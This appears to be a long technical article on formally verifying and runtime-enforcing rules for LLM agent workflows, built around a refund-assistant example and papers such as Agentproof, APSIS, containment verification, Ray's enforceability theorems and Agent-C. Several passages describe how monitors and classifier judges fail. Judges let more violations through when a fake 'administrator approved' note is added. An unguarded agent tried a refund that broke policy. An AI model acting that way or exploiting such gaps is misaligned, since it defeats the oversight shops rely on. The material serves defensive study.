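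To catch runs that never end, the checker needs a different test. It has to look for a loop made entirely of waiting pairs, because a workflow might circle among nodes forever while the email is still due. Often only the model can choose the exit from such a loop, and under the havoc assumption the model may never take it. The developer then has to limit the number of rounds in code.

### What the checkers have found

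Besides rules about order, Agentproof runs six checks on the structure of the graph:

- The start can reach every exit.
- Every node that a run can reach has a path to some exit.
- Only exits lack outgoing edges.
- Every edge out of a router is conditional.
- The workflow contains a human approval step.
- Every tool node names its tool.

The second check addresses loops with no exit, which can be expensive. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that cost $47,000 in model usage because two steps kept passing work back to each other. The paper's reconstruction of the code compiles without an error.

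Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows. Five had structural defects and ten had no human approval step. They also wrote 15 rules and checked them by searching the graphs and by simulating ten random runs per workflow. The search found one violation that the random runs missed. The structural checks, which don't include the search for rule violations, took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes. The 18 workflows had only 5 to 12 nodes each.

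Xavier and colleagues wrote the 18 workflows themselves and deliberately included known mistakes. Their results therefore show that the tool can find such mistakes, but the 28% figure does not measure how common structural defects are in deployed workflows. A missing approval step is also not always a defect, since a brainstorming assistant may not need one. Dantas and colleagues give their lowest grade, "Very Low", to the certainty of the evidence that such checks find structural defects in under a second.

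Chen and colleagues provide better evidence from real projects. They collected 861 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 frameworks and classified 783 as workflow bugs. Only about a quarter of these bugs were visible in the shape of the graph. The rest depended on how steps behave, as when two steps running in parallel write to the same variable and one result silently replaces the other. Their checker, APSIS, therefore adds facts about behavior to the graph, such as which inputs a step requires and how the framework merges simultaneous results, and then checks for 12 error patterns.

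They tested APSIS on 135 workflows with known bugs and on the repaired version of each:

| Method | Buggy workflows flagged | Repaired workflows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The frameworks' own validators | 0% | 0% |
| Three language models as judges | 77–88% | 49–67% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

The language models found roughly as many bugs as APSIS, but they flagged about half or more of the workflows that developers had already fixed. APSIS took a median of 0.7 seconds per workflow.

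Chen and colleagues then ran APSIS on more than 40 active open-source projects and found 36 new bugs in 21 repositories. The maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. In one project, the workflow returned its final revision without sending it to the reviewer, the same kind of bypass as the refund assistant's faulty edge. These numbers still don't measure how common such bugs are in deployed agents, because issue trackers record only the bugs that people notice and report. A clean result from APSIS also doesn't prove that a workflow follows a rule like R1, since the tool searches for known patterns of error and missed 16% of the bugs in its own test.

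### Assuming that the model does its part

None of these searches checks the model's decisions, but researchers could check decisions in an older kind of agent. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues developed model checking for "rational agents", programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) describes a vehicle controller of this type and how it was verified against rules about what must always or eventually be true. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) applies the same model checker to vehicles that join and leave an automated convoy. The rules can refer to a vehicle's goal of joining, its belief that it has an agreement to join, and its switch to automatic speed control. A model checker can read those beliefs and goals directly from the program, whereas a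 language model's weights contain no explicit list of them.

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap with an assumption. The system uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The first of its three layers checks the structure of the workflow, such as whether a step reads a variable that no earlier step has written. The second gives each step a contract, which states what must hold before the step and what should hold after it. Lean then checks that earlier steps establish what each later step requires. In the refund assistant, issue_refund needs the price paid, which read_order supplies. The check would fail if later steps could not see what read_order had found.

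A language model writes the contracts from the instructions for each step. Wang, Huang and colleagues reviewed 1,460 conditions in these contracts by hand and found 36 errors, and correcting them changed no verdict. The larger concern is that the second layer assumes the model can bring about a step's promised result whenever the step's starting conditions hold. This is nearly the opposite of the havoc assumption. If a workflow merely asked the model to confirm a customer's identity, the second layer could count the identity as confirmed. Its proofs are useful for establishing that a plan is coherent, but they would not protect the shop from a model that makes a mistake or follows a stranger's instructions. The third layer examines the trace after a run to find which step broke its contract, using Lean, ordinary programs and, for some conditions, a language model as judge.

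The paper's headline result is that workflows that pass the second layer outperform those that fail by 11.94%. This figure is the difference in the share of tasks completed, in percentage points, and does not measure violations of safety rules. For each of two benchmarks, Wang, Huang and colleagues chose three passing and three failing workflows at random and ran them with five models. On 50 hard software problems, the passing workflows solved 58.27% and the failing ones 43.47%, a gap of 14.80 points. On 100 questions about AI papers, the gap was 9.07 points, which brings the average of the two gaps to 11.94.

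The comparison has only three workflows on each side, and the groups may have differed in other ways. In a smaller but more direct experiment, Wang, Huang and colleagues repaired the defect that Lean had found in one failing software workflow, where steps had no access to earlier results. After the repair, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 52% to 62%, and GLM-5's from 48% to 60%.

The other headline figure, 7.47%, is the gain from revising workflows after failed attempts. A language model rewrote the workflow using the contract violations, the trace and the software test results, and the agents then tried the same problems again. The share solved rose from 56.93% to 64.40%. This gain reflects both another attempt and test feedback, so some of it might have come from the extra attempt alone.

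### Workflows that change

A check applies only to the version of the graph that was checked. Xavier and colleagues therefore propose running Agentproof automatically whenever a workflow changes, and blocking the release if it fails. This works when developers make the changes, but some frameworks also let a running program add agents or alter the permitted moves. The earlier check does not cover these changes, so the software must either check the new graph or forbid them.

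Saved runs can cause a similar problem. APSIS found a project that resumed saved runs in a workflow with a different shape. Suppose the refund assistant still has its faulty edge, and an unverified customer's request for $300 is waiting at ask_human. The developer deletes the edge, the new graph passes the check for R1, and the shop releases it. A staff member then approves the request, the saved run resumes at ask_human, and the shop pays an unverified customer. The check missed this because it covered only runs that begin at the new graph's start, and this run began in the old graph. The shop has to cancel such runs or check the new graph from every saved position as well.

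Some agents choose their next step by name while they run. If the code lists the possible names, a checker can include an edge in the workflow graph for each. When APSIS cannot determine an edge in advance, it assumes the edge is unsafe and gives the developer a warning that may be false. An agent can also write a new plan for every task. The developer cannot check such a plan before the run, but software can check it as the agent produces it. Dantas and colleagues consider planning during the run the dominant approach in realistic deployments, and list verifying it among the field's open problems.

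This method also doesn't work for the original refund assistant, with its free loop. The assistant's graph has one model node with edges to and from all five tools. A search for violations of R1 immediately finds the path from start to the model to issue_refund. That path is impossible if the orchestration code blocks refunds until its variable *verified* is true. But the variable is in the code, not the graph, so proving R1 for this assistant requires examining the code.

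## Proving the surrounding code for every possible model output

The informal proof for the refund assistant showed, by going through the language model's possible outputs, that none could lead to an unverified refund. Moon and Varshney turn this kind of argument into a general theorem, in a method they call containment verification. Real orchestration code also handles retries, timeouts, saved sessions and database errors, and a direct proof would have to account for all of these at every step. In their method, the developer instead proves the rule for a small abstract model of the system, then proves that the code does only what the abstract model can do.

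### States, actions and events

Both the abstract model and the code are labeled transition systems. Such a system has five parts, written (S, A, E, s⁰, →):

- S is the set of possible states.
- A is the set of actions that the language model can request.
- E is the set of boundary events, which record the effects that leave the software.
- s⁰ is the starting state.
- → is the set of possible steps. Each step goes from a state s, through an action a and an event e, to a next state s′.

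For the refund assistant, the abstract state can be just the set V of customers who have passed the identity check, which starts empty.

| Action requested | Possible outcome | Event | V afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| verify_identity for customer c | the one-time code is right | pass(c) | V with c added |
| verify_identity for customer c | the one-time code is wrong | fail(c) | unchanged |
| issue_refund of amount x on order o | the shop pays, but only if the owner of o is in V | pay(o, x) | unchanged |
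| issue_refund of amount x on order o | the software refuses | none | unchanged |
| any other tool call | the tool runs | read, question or email | unchanged |

An action may have several possible outcomes, but it must have at least one in every state so that no request can leave the system stuck. A refusal is also a step, and its event has no outside effect.

A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is a condition that is true or false of each step. R1 becomes

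e = pay(o, x) → owner(o) ∈ V,

where V is the set before the step. The formula needs no temporal operator because V already records who passed the check earlier, as the monitor did in the search of the workflow graph. Other rules use the rest of the policy's arguments. R3 limits the day's total after a refund, so it refers to s′, and a rule that the shop pays exactly the amount requested would compare a with e.

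### Matching the code to the abstract model

The code's state is more complicated than the abstract model's. Suppose the code keeps a session record with the conversation so far, some cached orders, a retry count and a field called *customer*, which holds the number of the last customer to pass the check. To connect this record to V, the developer defines when a state of the code matches a state of the abstract model. Here they match if *customer* is empty or identifies a customer in V. The developer also defines which events match, for example a payment in the code and the same payment in the abstract model.

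The code *refines* the abstract model if three conditions hold:

1. Start: the two starting states match.
2. Step: whenever the two states match and the code takes a step, the abstract model can take a step with the same action that produces a matching event and ends in a matching state.
3. Policy: for every such pair of steps, if the abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the code's step obeys the code's policy.

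Suppose a program sets *customer* as soon as the language model calls verify_identity, but doesn't clear it when the one-time code is wrong. After a failed check for customer A, the field still contains A, but V does not. The abstract model has no step that produces fail(A) and ends in a matching state, so the step condition does not hold and the proof checker rejects the proof.

The policy condition guards against careless matching. If someone matched payments in the code to the event "none", the step condition would be easy to satisfy. But code that could make an unverified payment would still fail the policy condition, because that payment violates R1 while an abstract step with no payment always obeys it.

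The abstract model must be able to refuse refunds, even legitimate ones. If A and then B pass the check in one conversation, V contains both, but *customer* holds only B, so the code will refuse a refund on A's order. This doesn't break R1, and the step condition holds because the abstract model can also refuse. The abstract model limits what the code may do but doesn't require it to do anything, so code that refused every refund would also refine it.

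### The soundness theorem

Two facts go into the theorem. The abstract model obeys its policy at every step for every possible sequence of actions, and the code refines the abstract model. The conclusion is that the code obeys its own policy at every step, however the language model chooses its actions. The proof is an induction along a run:

1. Take any way of choosing actions and any run that the code can produce under it.
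2. By the start condition, the code and the abstract model begin in matching states.
3. Suppose their states match after i steps, and the language model requests action aᵢ. By the step condition, the abstract model can take a step with the same action that ends in a state matching the code's next one. Repeating this builds an abstract run with exactly the same actions as the real run.
4. The abstract model obeys its policy for every sequence of actions, so it obeys its policy throughout this run.
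5. By the policy condition, the code obeys its own policy at every step of the real run.

For R1, the table above establishes the first of the two facts. Only one row contains a payment, and it requires the order's owner to be in V. Suppose customer A passes the check and then requests a refund on order 5020, which belongs to B. The code looks up the owner, finds that *customer* is somebody else, and refuses. The abstract model can refuse too, so the states still match. This closes the gap left by the single variable *verified*, as long as the order record lists the right owner.

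In this argument, the language model is only a source of actions and can be any function from the history so far to a next action. If the model picks its outputs at random, the argument applies to each possible result of the random draws. The first fact covers every sequence of actions, so the result does not depend on the model's capability or training. Moon and Varshney compare this to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control fails.

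### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem is about a mathematical description of the code. Whether it holds for the running system depends on the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct but that the proof doesn't show to be correct.

The largest assumption is effect exclusivity, which means that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface. Suppose the shop later adds a reporting plug-in that can run short scripts in the same process that holds the password for the payment service. A script could then pay a refund directly. The theorem would still be true, but it would not cover this payment. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the verified code inside a sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict what a process can reach. Sandboxes can fail too. In April 2026 researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw that had existed in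 the Linux kernel for nearly a decade and let ordinary users gain full control.

The policy must also be correct, because a proof can be valid even if the policy is wrong. Moon and Varshney add the definitions of matching states and events to the trusted base. This seems more cautious than necessary for the theorem as stated, since its conclusion refers only to the code's policy and any matching that meets the three conditions is sufficient. The definitions do need to be trusted if the developer uses them to write that policy.

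A parser turns the language model's text into a typed action, and a small piece of unverified code passes that action to the verified program. If the parser misreads order 4417 as 4471, the action is wrong, but the proof still covers it because it covers every possible action. A value outside the type is more dangerous because the proof doesn't cover it. Suppose the proof treats amounts as whole numbers of cents, but the parser accepts Python's special value "not a number". The test "is this greater than 100?" is false for that value, so a line that refuses large refunds would let it pass.

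Finally, the proof checker and the compiler have to work. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Lean, the proof language Lean4Agent uses, has had bugs. Programmers have written Lean's small central checker in several languages so that users can compare the results. The software that a verified program runs on can also fail. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes feeding random inputs to a verified version of zlib, a compression library, and finding a memory error in the Lean runtime it relied on.

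Developers can shrink the trusted base with extra work. In *seL4* (2009), a proof of an operating-system kernel, Klein, Andronick and colleagues had to assume that the compiler was correct. Kaashoek (2026) removes this assumption for another small kernel, xv6, by proving facts about the compiled program, but still has to trust the description of the hardware. Agent software has not yet reached this level of verification. The proof for *Agenra* (2026), a system with a Lean-verified core for authorizing agents' actions, does not cover the declarations of what each tool does, the transport of data between components, the compiler or any hidden effects.

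Moon and Varshney's Dafny proof also leaves out timing and concurrency. If the deployed program handles two requests at once, it might do something that no run of the transition system does.

### Why the width of the interface matters

The proof covers every value of the action type, so the type determines which rules a policy can express. An issue_refund action consists of an order number and an amount, and its effect is the same every time, so the policy can test both fields.

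Now suppose the shop replaces the five tools with one, run_shell, whose only argument is a line of text. To state R1, the policy would have to determine from that text whether a command pays a refund. The command might run a script that the agent wrote earlier or just downloaded. No program can determine what every possible script will do, so the proof could not rule out an unverified refund. The shop could permit only a short list of exact commands, but that would again be a narrow interface.

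The shop can also narrow what the language model can request by replacing issue_refund with refund_in_full, which takes only an order number. The code then reads the amount from the order record, so the model can't request an excessive amount, although the code must still refuse a second refund on the same order. The drawback is that the assistant can no longer offer a partial refund, such as $15 back for a scratched lampshade.

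This makes the choice of tools a safety decision, which outsiders can inspect more easily than a model's training. Each new kind of action adds cases to the proof, and Moon and Varshney have not yet tried an interface with dozens of kinds of action.

### The PocketFlow proof

PocketFlow is a framework of about 100 lines that moves an agent from node to node of a workflow graph. The interface for it has only four variants of action. Under the policy, the agent may read only files inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps.

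Language models wrote the specification and the proof in a seven-phase pipeline that is itself a PocketFlow program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the source code, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the reasoning and writing. When Dafny rejected a proof, the pipeline revised the proof file and retried, up to a fixed limit. Dafny then compiled the verified program to Python. To check this last step, Moon and Varshney gave the Python program mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only the permitted ones.

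They ran the pipeline four times in total on two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used 1.6 million to 3.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so nearly all the effort went into finding the proofs rather than checking them.

The file rule shows how much still depends on the policy. Its formal version requires every recorded path to start with the workspace's path. If the workspace is /work, /work/../payroll.txt passes, even though the two dots lead out of it. Unless other code simplifies paths first, an agent could read the payroll file without breaking the rule that Dafny proved.

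### Rules that only describe the code

A language model that writes a rule while looking at the code may simply describe what the code does. Given the faulty session code above, it might propose "no refund unless *customer* is filled in". The code satisfies this rule but still pays people who failed the check.

Moon and Varshney try to prevent this with an information barrier. When the pipeline derives the safety rule, it gives the language model a template for the rule and the interface contract, which describes the types that nodes exchange, but none of the implementation. A later step reads the code and builds a model of the code, but cannot change the rule. Once the contract, the template and the language model's weights are fixed, the rule carries no further information about the code. Some information can still get through, because an earlier phase derives the contract from the source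 code, and the language model may have memorized a public framework from its training data.

Each specification then has to pass three gates before the final proof attempt:

| Gate | What the pipeline does | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | parses the Dafny files and checks their types, within 30 seconds | success |
| Vacuity | strips the proof's main invariant to almost nothing and empties the supporting lemmas | Dafny rejects the proof |
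| Discrimination | has a language model insert a plausible modeling error into the proof file | Dafny rejects the proof |

The last two gates are mutation tests applied to the proof.

One rule passed all three gates even though it restricted nothing. The document workflow lists the documents the agent has read and those it may read, but the template had fields only for file paths, tool calls and steps. In the run without the barrier, the language model had access to the code, which showed that documents were not tool calls, so it left the list of tool calls empty throughout. The rule "every tool call is on the approved list" was therefore trivially true, and nothing in the specification restricted which documents the agent read. The gates missed this because the changes they make target the structural part of the proof, not each clause of the safety rule.

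With the barrier in place, the language model used the tool-call field to stand for documents, and the rule did restrict them. So the language model that had more information about the code produced the rule that restricted less. On the file-reading workflow, where the template fit, the barrier made little difference to the rules. Two workflows are too few to show how often either result occurs, but Moon and Varshney sensibly suggest checking that each clause of the rule has something to restrict in at least one reachable state.

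### The falling cost of proof

Until recently, few developers would have considered proofs of this kind. The standard example is seL4, the kernel that Klein, Andronick and colleagues verified. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, counts 200,000 lines of proof for 7,500 lines of verified C code, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. The verification took 20 person-years, and the whole project, including design and coding, took about 25.

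Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software with generated inputs to find crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. Claude turned the existing tests into formal statements about every input and then wrote the proofs.

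Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. That is nearly 1.5 million lines per library, about seven times the length of the entire seL4 proof. Nobody has to read them, because the small checking program inside Rocq, another proof language, accepts only valid steps. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense in a proof, since the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

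The proofs establish that 239 test programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. This goes well beyond testing. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that one bug Claude found along the way, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. But the result holds only for single-threaded programs on a model of one processor type and of Linux. It covers only the parts of each library the test programs use, in some cases after Claude had patched them. Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets it could not prove, so the 123 libraries are the successes from a larger set.

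The comparison with seL4 is also uneven because the seL4 proof established much more. Klein and colleagues proved functional correctness, meaning that the kernel always does what its specification requires, which implies, among other things, that it never crashes. An image decoder could satisfy Anthropic's proofs and still return the wrong picture. Likewise, a refund program could pass a no-crash proof and still pay a stranger.

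Google DeepMind's work on Signal, the encrypted messaging protocol, is closer to what the refund assistant needs, since it concerns rules specific to the application. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that DeepMind's agents wrote over six million lines of Lean in four weeks to prove that Signal's core cryptographic code has the security properties that experts had specified. When the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, the system proved both versions insecure. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* adds that the work covered parts of the protocol, not the whole app, that earlier proofs by the Signal Foundation sped it up, and that Google did not disclose the cost. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool completed a different Signal verification project in half a day for less than $500, whereas three specialists had needed five months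 for a similar task.

Evidence from compression libraries and cryptography may not apply to agent frameworks, which have more concurrency and more contact with outside services. Still, PocketFlow's small size now seems a weaker objection than it would have a few years ago. If language models can prove facts about the machine code of large libraries, they should be able to do the same for a few thousand lines of orchestration code.

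The effort needed to write a good specification has fallen less than the effort needed to prove code correct. DeepMind's human experts reviewed every specification in the Signal project. Andronick and Klein, who co-wrote the seL4 proof, warn in Inc. Russia that developers who let AI write their specifications may get a false sense of security. In the refund assistant example, if the shop rewrites its session code, R1 stays the same and a language model can search for a new proof, as Claude did for the libraries it patched. But if the shop adds a sixth tool that issues store credit, somebody has to decide whether store credit counts as a refund.

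## Blocking forbidden actions while the agent runs

Once the shop has decided what counts as a refund, software has to block the forbidden ones. The session code did this by comparing the order's owner with the *customer* field just before the payment. That comparison is a small gate, a program that allows, blocks or replaces a proposed tool call before it takes effect. A shop with several rules can put them all in one gate in front of the tools, so that a developer who adds a tool is less likely to forget the rules.

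### How a gate decides

To enforce R1, a gate only has to remember who has passed the identity check. R3, the daily limit on refunds to one customer, also requires arithmetic. The gate keeps a total for each customer and day. When the model proposes a refund, the gate adds the amount to the total and compares the sum with $500 before contacting the payment service. One customer's day might look like this:

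| Proposed refund | Total so far | Total if paid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 | $0 | $180 | allow |
| $220 | $180 | $400 | allow |
| $90 | $400 | $490 | allow |
| $20 | $490 | $510 | block |
| $10 | $490 | $500 | allow |

Blocking the $20 refund leaves the total at $490, so the later $10 refund is still allowed. The gate enforces other rules the same way. It stores a state and computes the state that would follow the proposed action. If the rule permits the new state, the gate allows the action and updates its state. Otherwise, it blocks the action and keeps its current state.

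Two conversations with the same customer could each propose a $10 refund at the same moment. If both read the total as $490 before either changes it, both refunds pass, and the customer gets $510. To prevent this, the gate has to check the total against the limit and add the refund to it in one indivisible step, which reserves the amount before the payment. If the payment service reports a failure, the gate releases the reservation. If the service doesn't respond, the gate keeps the reservation because the money may have gone out.

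A gate can also replace a call. Instead of blocking the $20 refund, it could refund $10 or call ask_human. The replacement must also obey the rules. The orchestration code must tell the model about the change, or the assistant may promise the customer $20 in its next email.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

Schneider (2000) showed that monitors that watch a program and halt it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties. Any other rule has violations that no finite part of a run reveals, so the monitor has no definite point at which to halt. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) showed that edit automata, monitors that can hold back an action and release it later, can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) applied enforcement to learned controllers. Their *shield* checks each action the controller chooses and intervenes if the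 action would break a safety rule. It relies on a finite model of the controller's surroundings.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to agents whose actions carry data, such as amounts of money, and often cannot be undone. A good gate must be *sound*, meaning that the actions that take effect never break the rule, whatever the model proposes. A gate that blocked everything would meet this condition, so a good gate must also be *transparent*, meaning that if the proposed actions obey the rule, it lets all of them through unchanged.

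Ray's theorem covers any rule that at least one run obeys. A gate can be sound and transparent for such a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and a program can determine, from any finite history, whether a violation has already occurred. (The main version of the theorem concerns gates built as automata with stored values and counters, and the same argument covers any gate that a computer can run.)

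One direction of the proof is simple. If a program can recognize violations, the gate runs it on the history plus the proposed action, and blocks the action if the program finds a violation. The table for R3 is an example. The other direction shows that no gate works if the rule is not a safety property:

1. If the rule is not a safety property, some endless run x breaks it, even though every finite beginning of x could still continue in a way that obeys it.
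2. Suppose the model proposes the first action of x. Some run that obeys the rule also starts with this action, so a transparent gate must allow it.
3. The same holds for the second action, the third and so on. The gate decides from the history and the current proposal, and at each point these are identical to those of a run that obeys the rule.
4. The gate therefore allows all of x, which breaks the rule, so the gate is not sound.

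Choosing at random doesn't help, because the gate would have to allow each action of x with probability one.

The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" is an example. If the gate blocks a payment the model proposes, it interferes with a run that might have followed the rule, because the confirmation could have come next. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the run breaks the rule, and the gate cannot get the money back. An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation arrived and then release both. Ray's gates can't do this because they have to decide on each call when the model proposes it. Holding the payment would also fail if the confirmation is a receipt from the payment service, since the service issues no receipt until the payment goes through.

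The shop can often find a safety property that achieves most of what it wants. A gate can enforce "No second payment until the first is confirmed", which limits unconfirmed payments to one. Agentproof's monitors check this weaker rule when their written policy contains "eventually". "Every payment is confirmed within ten minutes" is also a safety property, but a gate cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing. Ray cites earlier work by Basin and colleagues (2013) that separates the events a monitor can control from those it can only observe. If the shop wants an email after every refund, the simplest solution is for the orchestration code to send a standard one itself.

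### Checking the rules in advance

Before turning on a gate, the shop wants to know whether each rule can ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can answer this question in every case if the rule language has two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero.

The proof relies on the Minsky machine, a simple machine with two such counters that can carry out any computation. For any program on this machine, one can write a rule that executes one instruction each time the agent acts and declares a violation when the program halts. The rule can block something only if the program halts, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program halts. The gate still works, because it only has to execute one instruction per action, but the shop loses the assurance that a checker can always analyze the rule beforehand.

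Ray also describes a class of rules for which a checker can always find the answer, using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the rules. The main conditions are that counters never go down, each action affects only the counters of the customer (or other key) it names, and the rule compares counters only with fixed numbers.

R3 belongs to this class if each customer has a separate counter for each day. The counters then never need resetting, but a trusted clock has to supply the date. Two shortcuts make the analysis manageable. The checker can treat all totals over $500 as one value, and it can track a single customer, because customers' totals don't affect each other. Ray proves that these shortcuts are exact for every rule in the class.

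Small changes can take a rule outside this class. "A customer's refunds never exceed their purchases" compares two totals that only go up, but the difference between them can go down, which puts the rule outside the class. Counting reservations can do the same, because releasing one after a failed payment is a subtraction. R3 stays in the class because it counts only refunds the shop has paid. A checker may still succeed on a rule outside the class, but Ray's theorem no longer guarantees that it will.

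### When a classifier has to judge

Ray's enforcement theorem assumes that the gate can determine whether each proposition is true. For R4, the rule about other customers' personal data, a classifier has to estimate this, so the gate can miss fewer violations only by blocking more permitted actions.

A typical classifier gives each email a score, and the gate blocks emails that score at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer violations through but blocks more harmless emails. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, each miss rate has a lowest possible rate of false blocks for the information available about the email, and combining classifiers that use the same information cannot lower it further. The chance of missing at least one forbidden email also grows with the number of attempts. With a 5% miss rate and independent misses, it is about 64% for 20 forbidden emails.

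The shop can choose the threshold from examples so that the average miss rate stays below a target, as long as future violations resemble the examples. With n known violations and a target miss rate δ, Ray sets the threshold at the k-th lowest violation score, where k is (n + 1)δ rounded down. Ray tested 23 judges, nearly all of them general language models, on 97 legitimate tasks and 35 malicious ones, using half of the examples to set each threshold. Half of the malicious tasks is 17 or 18 violations, which is too few for a 5% target because k rounds down to zero and the gate has to block everything. At a 10% target, a gate using Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, missed about 1% of the malicious tasks but blocked 78% of the legitimate ones.

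These judges were given short task descriptions instead of full tool calls, and many were small models, so current classifiers may do much better. In a separate test on 60 tool calls with the same 10% target, a judge with 3 billion parameters blocked 58% of legitimate calls, while one with 7 billion blocked 3%.

Classifiers can also be fooled. When Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, the miss rate at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Adding such a note to a refund request would not change the sum the gate computes for R3.

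Blocking can also change what the agent does next. Ray ran a small agent on 389 tasks containing attacks, with and without a gate that used the 3-billion-parameter judge. The attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 tasks, and only with it in five. So the shop can't predict a gate's performance from the classifier's scores on old runs alone.

Given these limits, it makes sense to use a classifier only where a rule needs one. *Sapien* (2026) presents a rule language that does this. It allows a call only if the history plus that call could begin a permitted sequence. It checks order and data exactly, and sends a language model only the conditions written in ordinary English.

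### What different designs guarantee

AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2026), uses rules that each have a triggering event, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the action or asking a person. For R1, the event would be a proposed refund and the condition would be that the customer has not passed the identity check. Ray's analysis implies that AgentSpec can enforce such rules exactly if the software can evaluate their conditions exactly. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, object that AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to facts stored inside the tools, such as who owns an order, and that it provides no formal guarantee of enforcement. The two assessments are probably compatible, because a gate can perfectly enforce the rules it can express and still be unable to express full R1, which depends on who owns the order.

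VeriGuard (Miculicich et al., 2025) addresses a different risk, that the code implementing a rule contains a mistake. A language model writes the policy as code, and a verifier proves that the code meets a formal specification before the gate uses it. This check would catch code for R3 that added up the wrong customer's refunds, but it would not catch a wrong limit in the specification.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) instead verifies the part of the gate that evaluates rules. Its central theorem, proved in Lean, is that for every formula and every history, the evaluator returns true exactly when the history satisfies the formula. The proof orders the history from newest event to oldest, so the past operators "once" and "since" become "eventually" and "until". Because the theorem covers every formula in the language, the shop could add a rule without another proof about the evaluator.

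Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, intervenes while the model is still writing a tool call:

1. It parses the partly written text into a proposed call.
2. It looks up any facts that the rules need, such as the owner of an order.
3. It translates the rules into logical formulas and uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying such formulas, to check whether the call would break a rule.
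4. If so, it backs up and has the model generate again, with a penalty on the choice that caused the violation. It repeats this until it gets a permitted call or reaches a limit on retries.

For models such as Claude and GPT, whose providers do not expose the probability of every possible next token, Agent-C can only reject a complete call and request another. Whether or not it has these probabilities, Agent-C gives the same kind of guarantee as an ordinary gate. Ray proves that letting a gate replace calls does not enlarge the set of rules it can enforce. However, Agent-C can increase how often the agent finds a permitted way to finish its task.

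Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C in December 2025 on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. They compared it with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, which uses a language model to judge the agent's output. A task counts as completed only if the agent also follows the rules.

| Guard | Conformance to the rules, average for open-weight models | Shop tasks completed, Qwen3-32B |
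|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 82.3% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5's conformance to the rules rose from 77.4% to 100%, and its task completion rate rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. GPT-5's conformance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its completion rate from 66.1% to 70.6%. Perfect conformance is expected because Agent-C checks every call against the rules. The completion rates are more informative, since blocking every call would also have achieved 100% conformance. Newer models may break fewer rules on their own and so gain less from Agent-C.

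One of the paper's rules also shows that an agent can conform 100% to a formula and still violate the policy behind it. The shop's policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. When a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a guard tried to send it, while Agent-C refused. But the formula, as printed, accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card" and doesn't check whose card it is. Unless the refund tool checks this, a customer could direct the refund to somebody else's gift card without breaking the formal rule.

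### AWS Greenlight

In December 2026 AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that drafts rules for an agent, checks them and deploys them to a gate. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a team selects material such as procedures, security standards and logs of tool calls, and a language model drafts policies from it. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* adds that Greenlight infers rules from the agent's past behavior, to capture practices that nobody wrote down. Inferring rules from behavior carries the same risk as writing them while looking at the code. If the refund assistant has often paid small refunds without an identity check, a rule inferred from its logs might permit it to keep doing so. People therefore have to review the drafts before approving them.

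Greenlight then translates the rules into logic and looks for gaps and conflicts. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that these include combinations of access that could let an agent do something unintended. If Greenlight finds a sequence of actions that breaks a rule, it shows the team that sequence. Before accepting a change, the team can also see which recorded calls it would have blocked.

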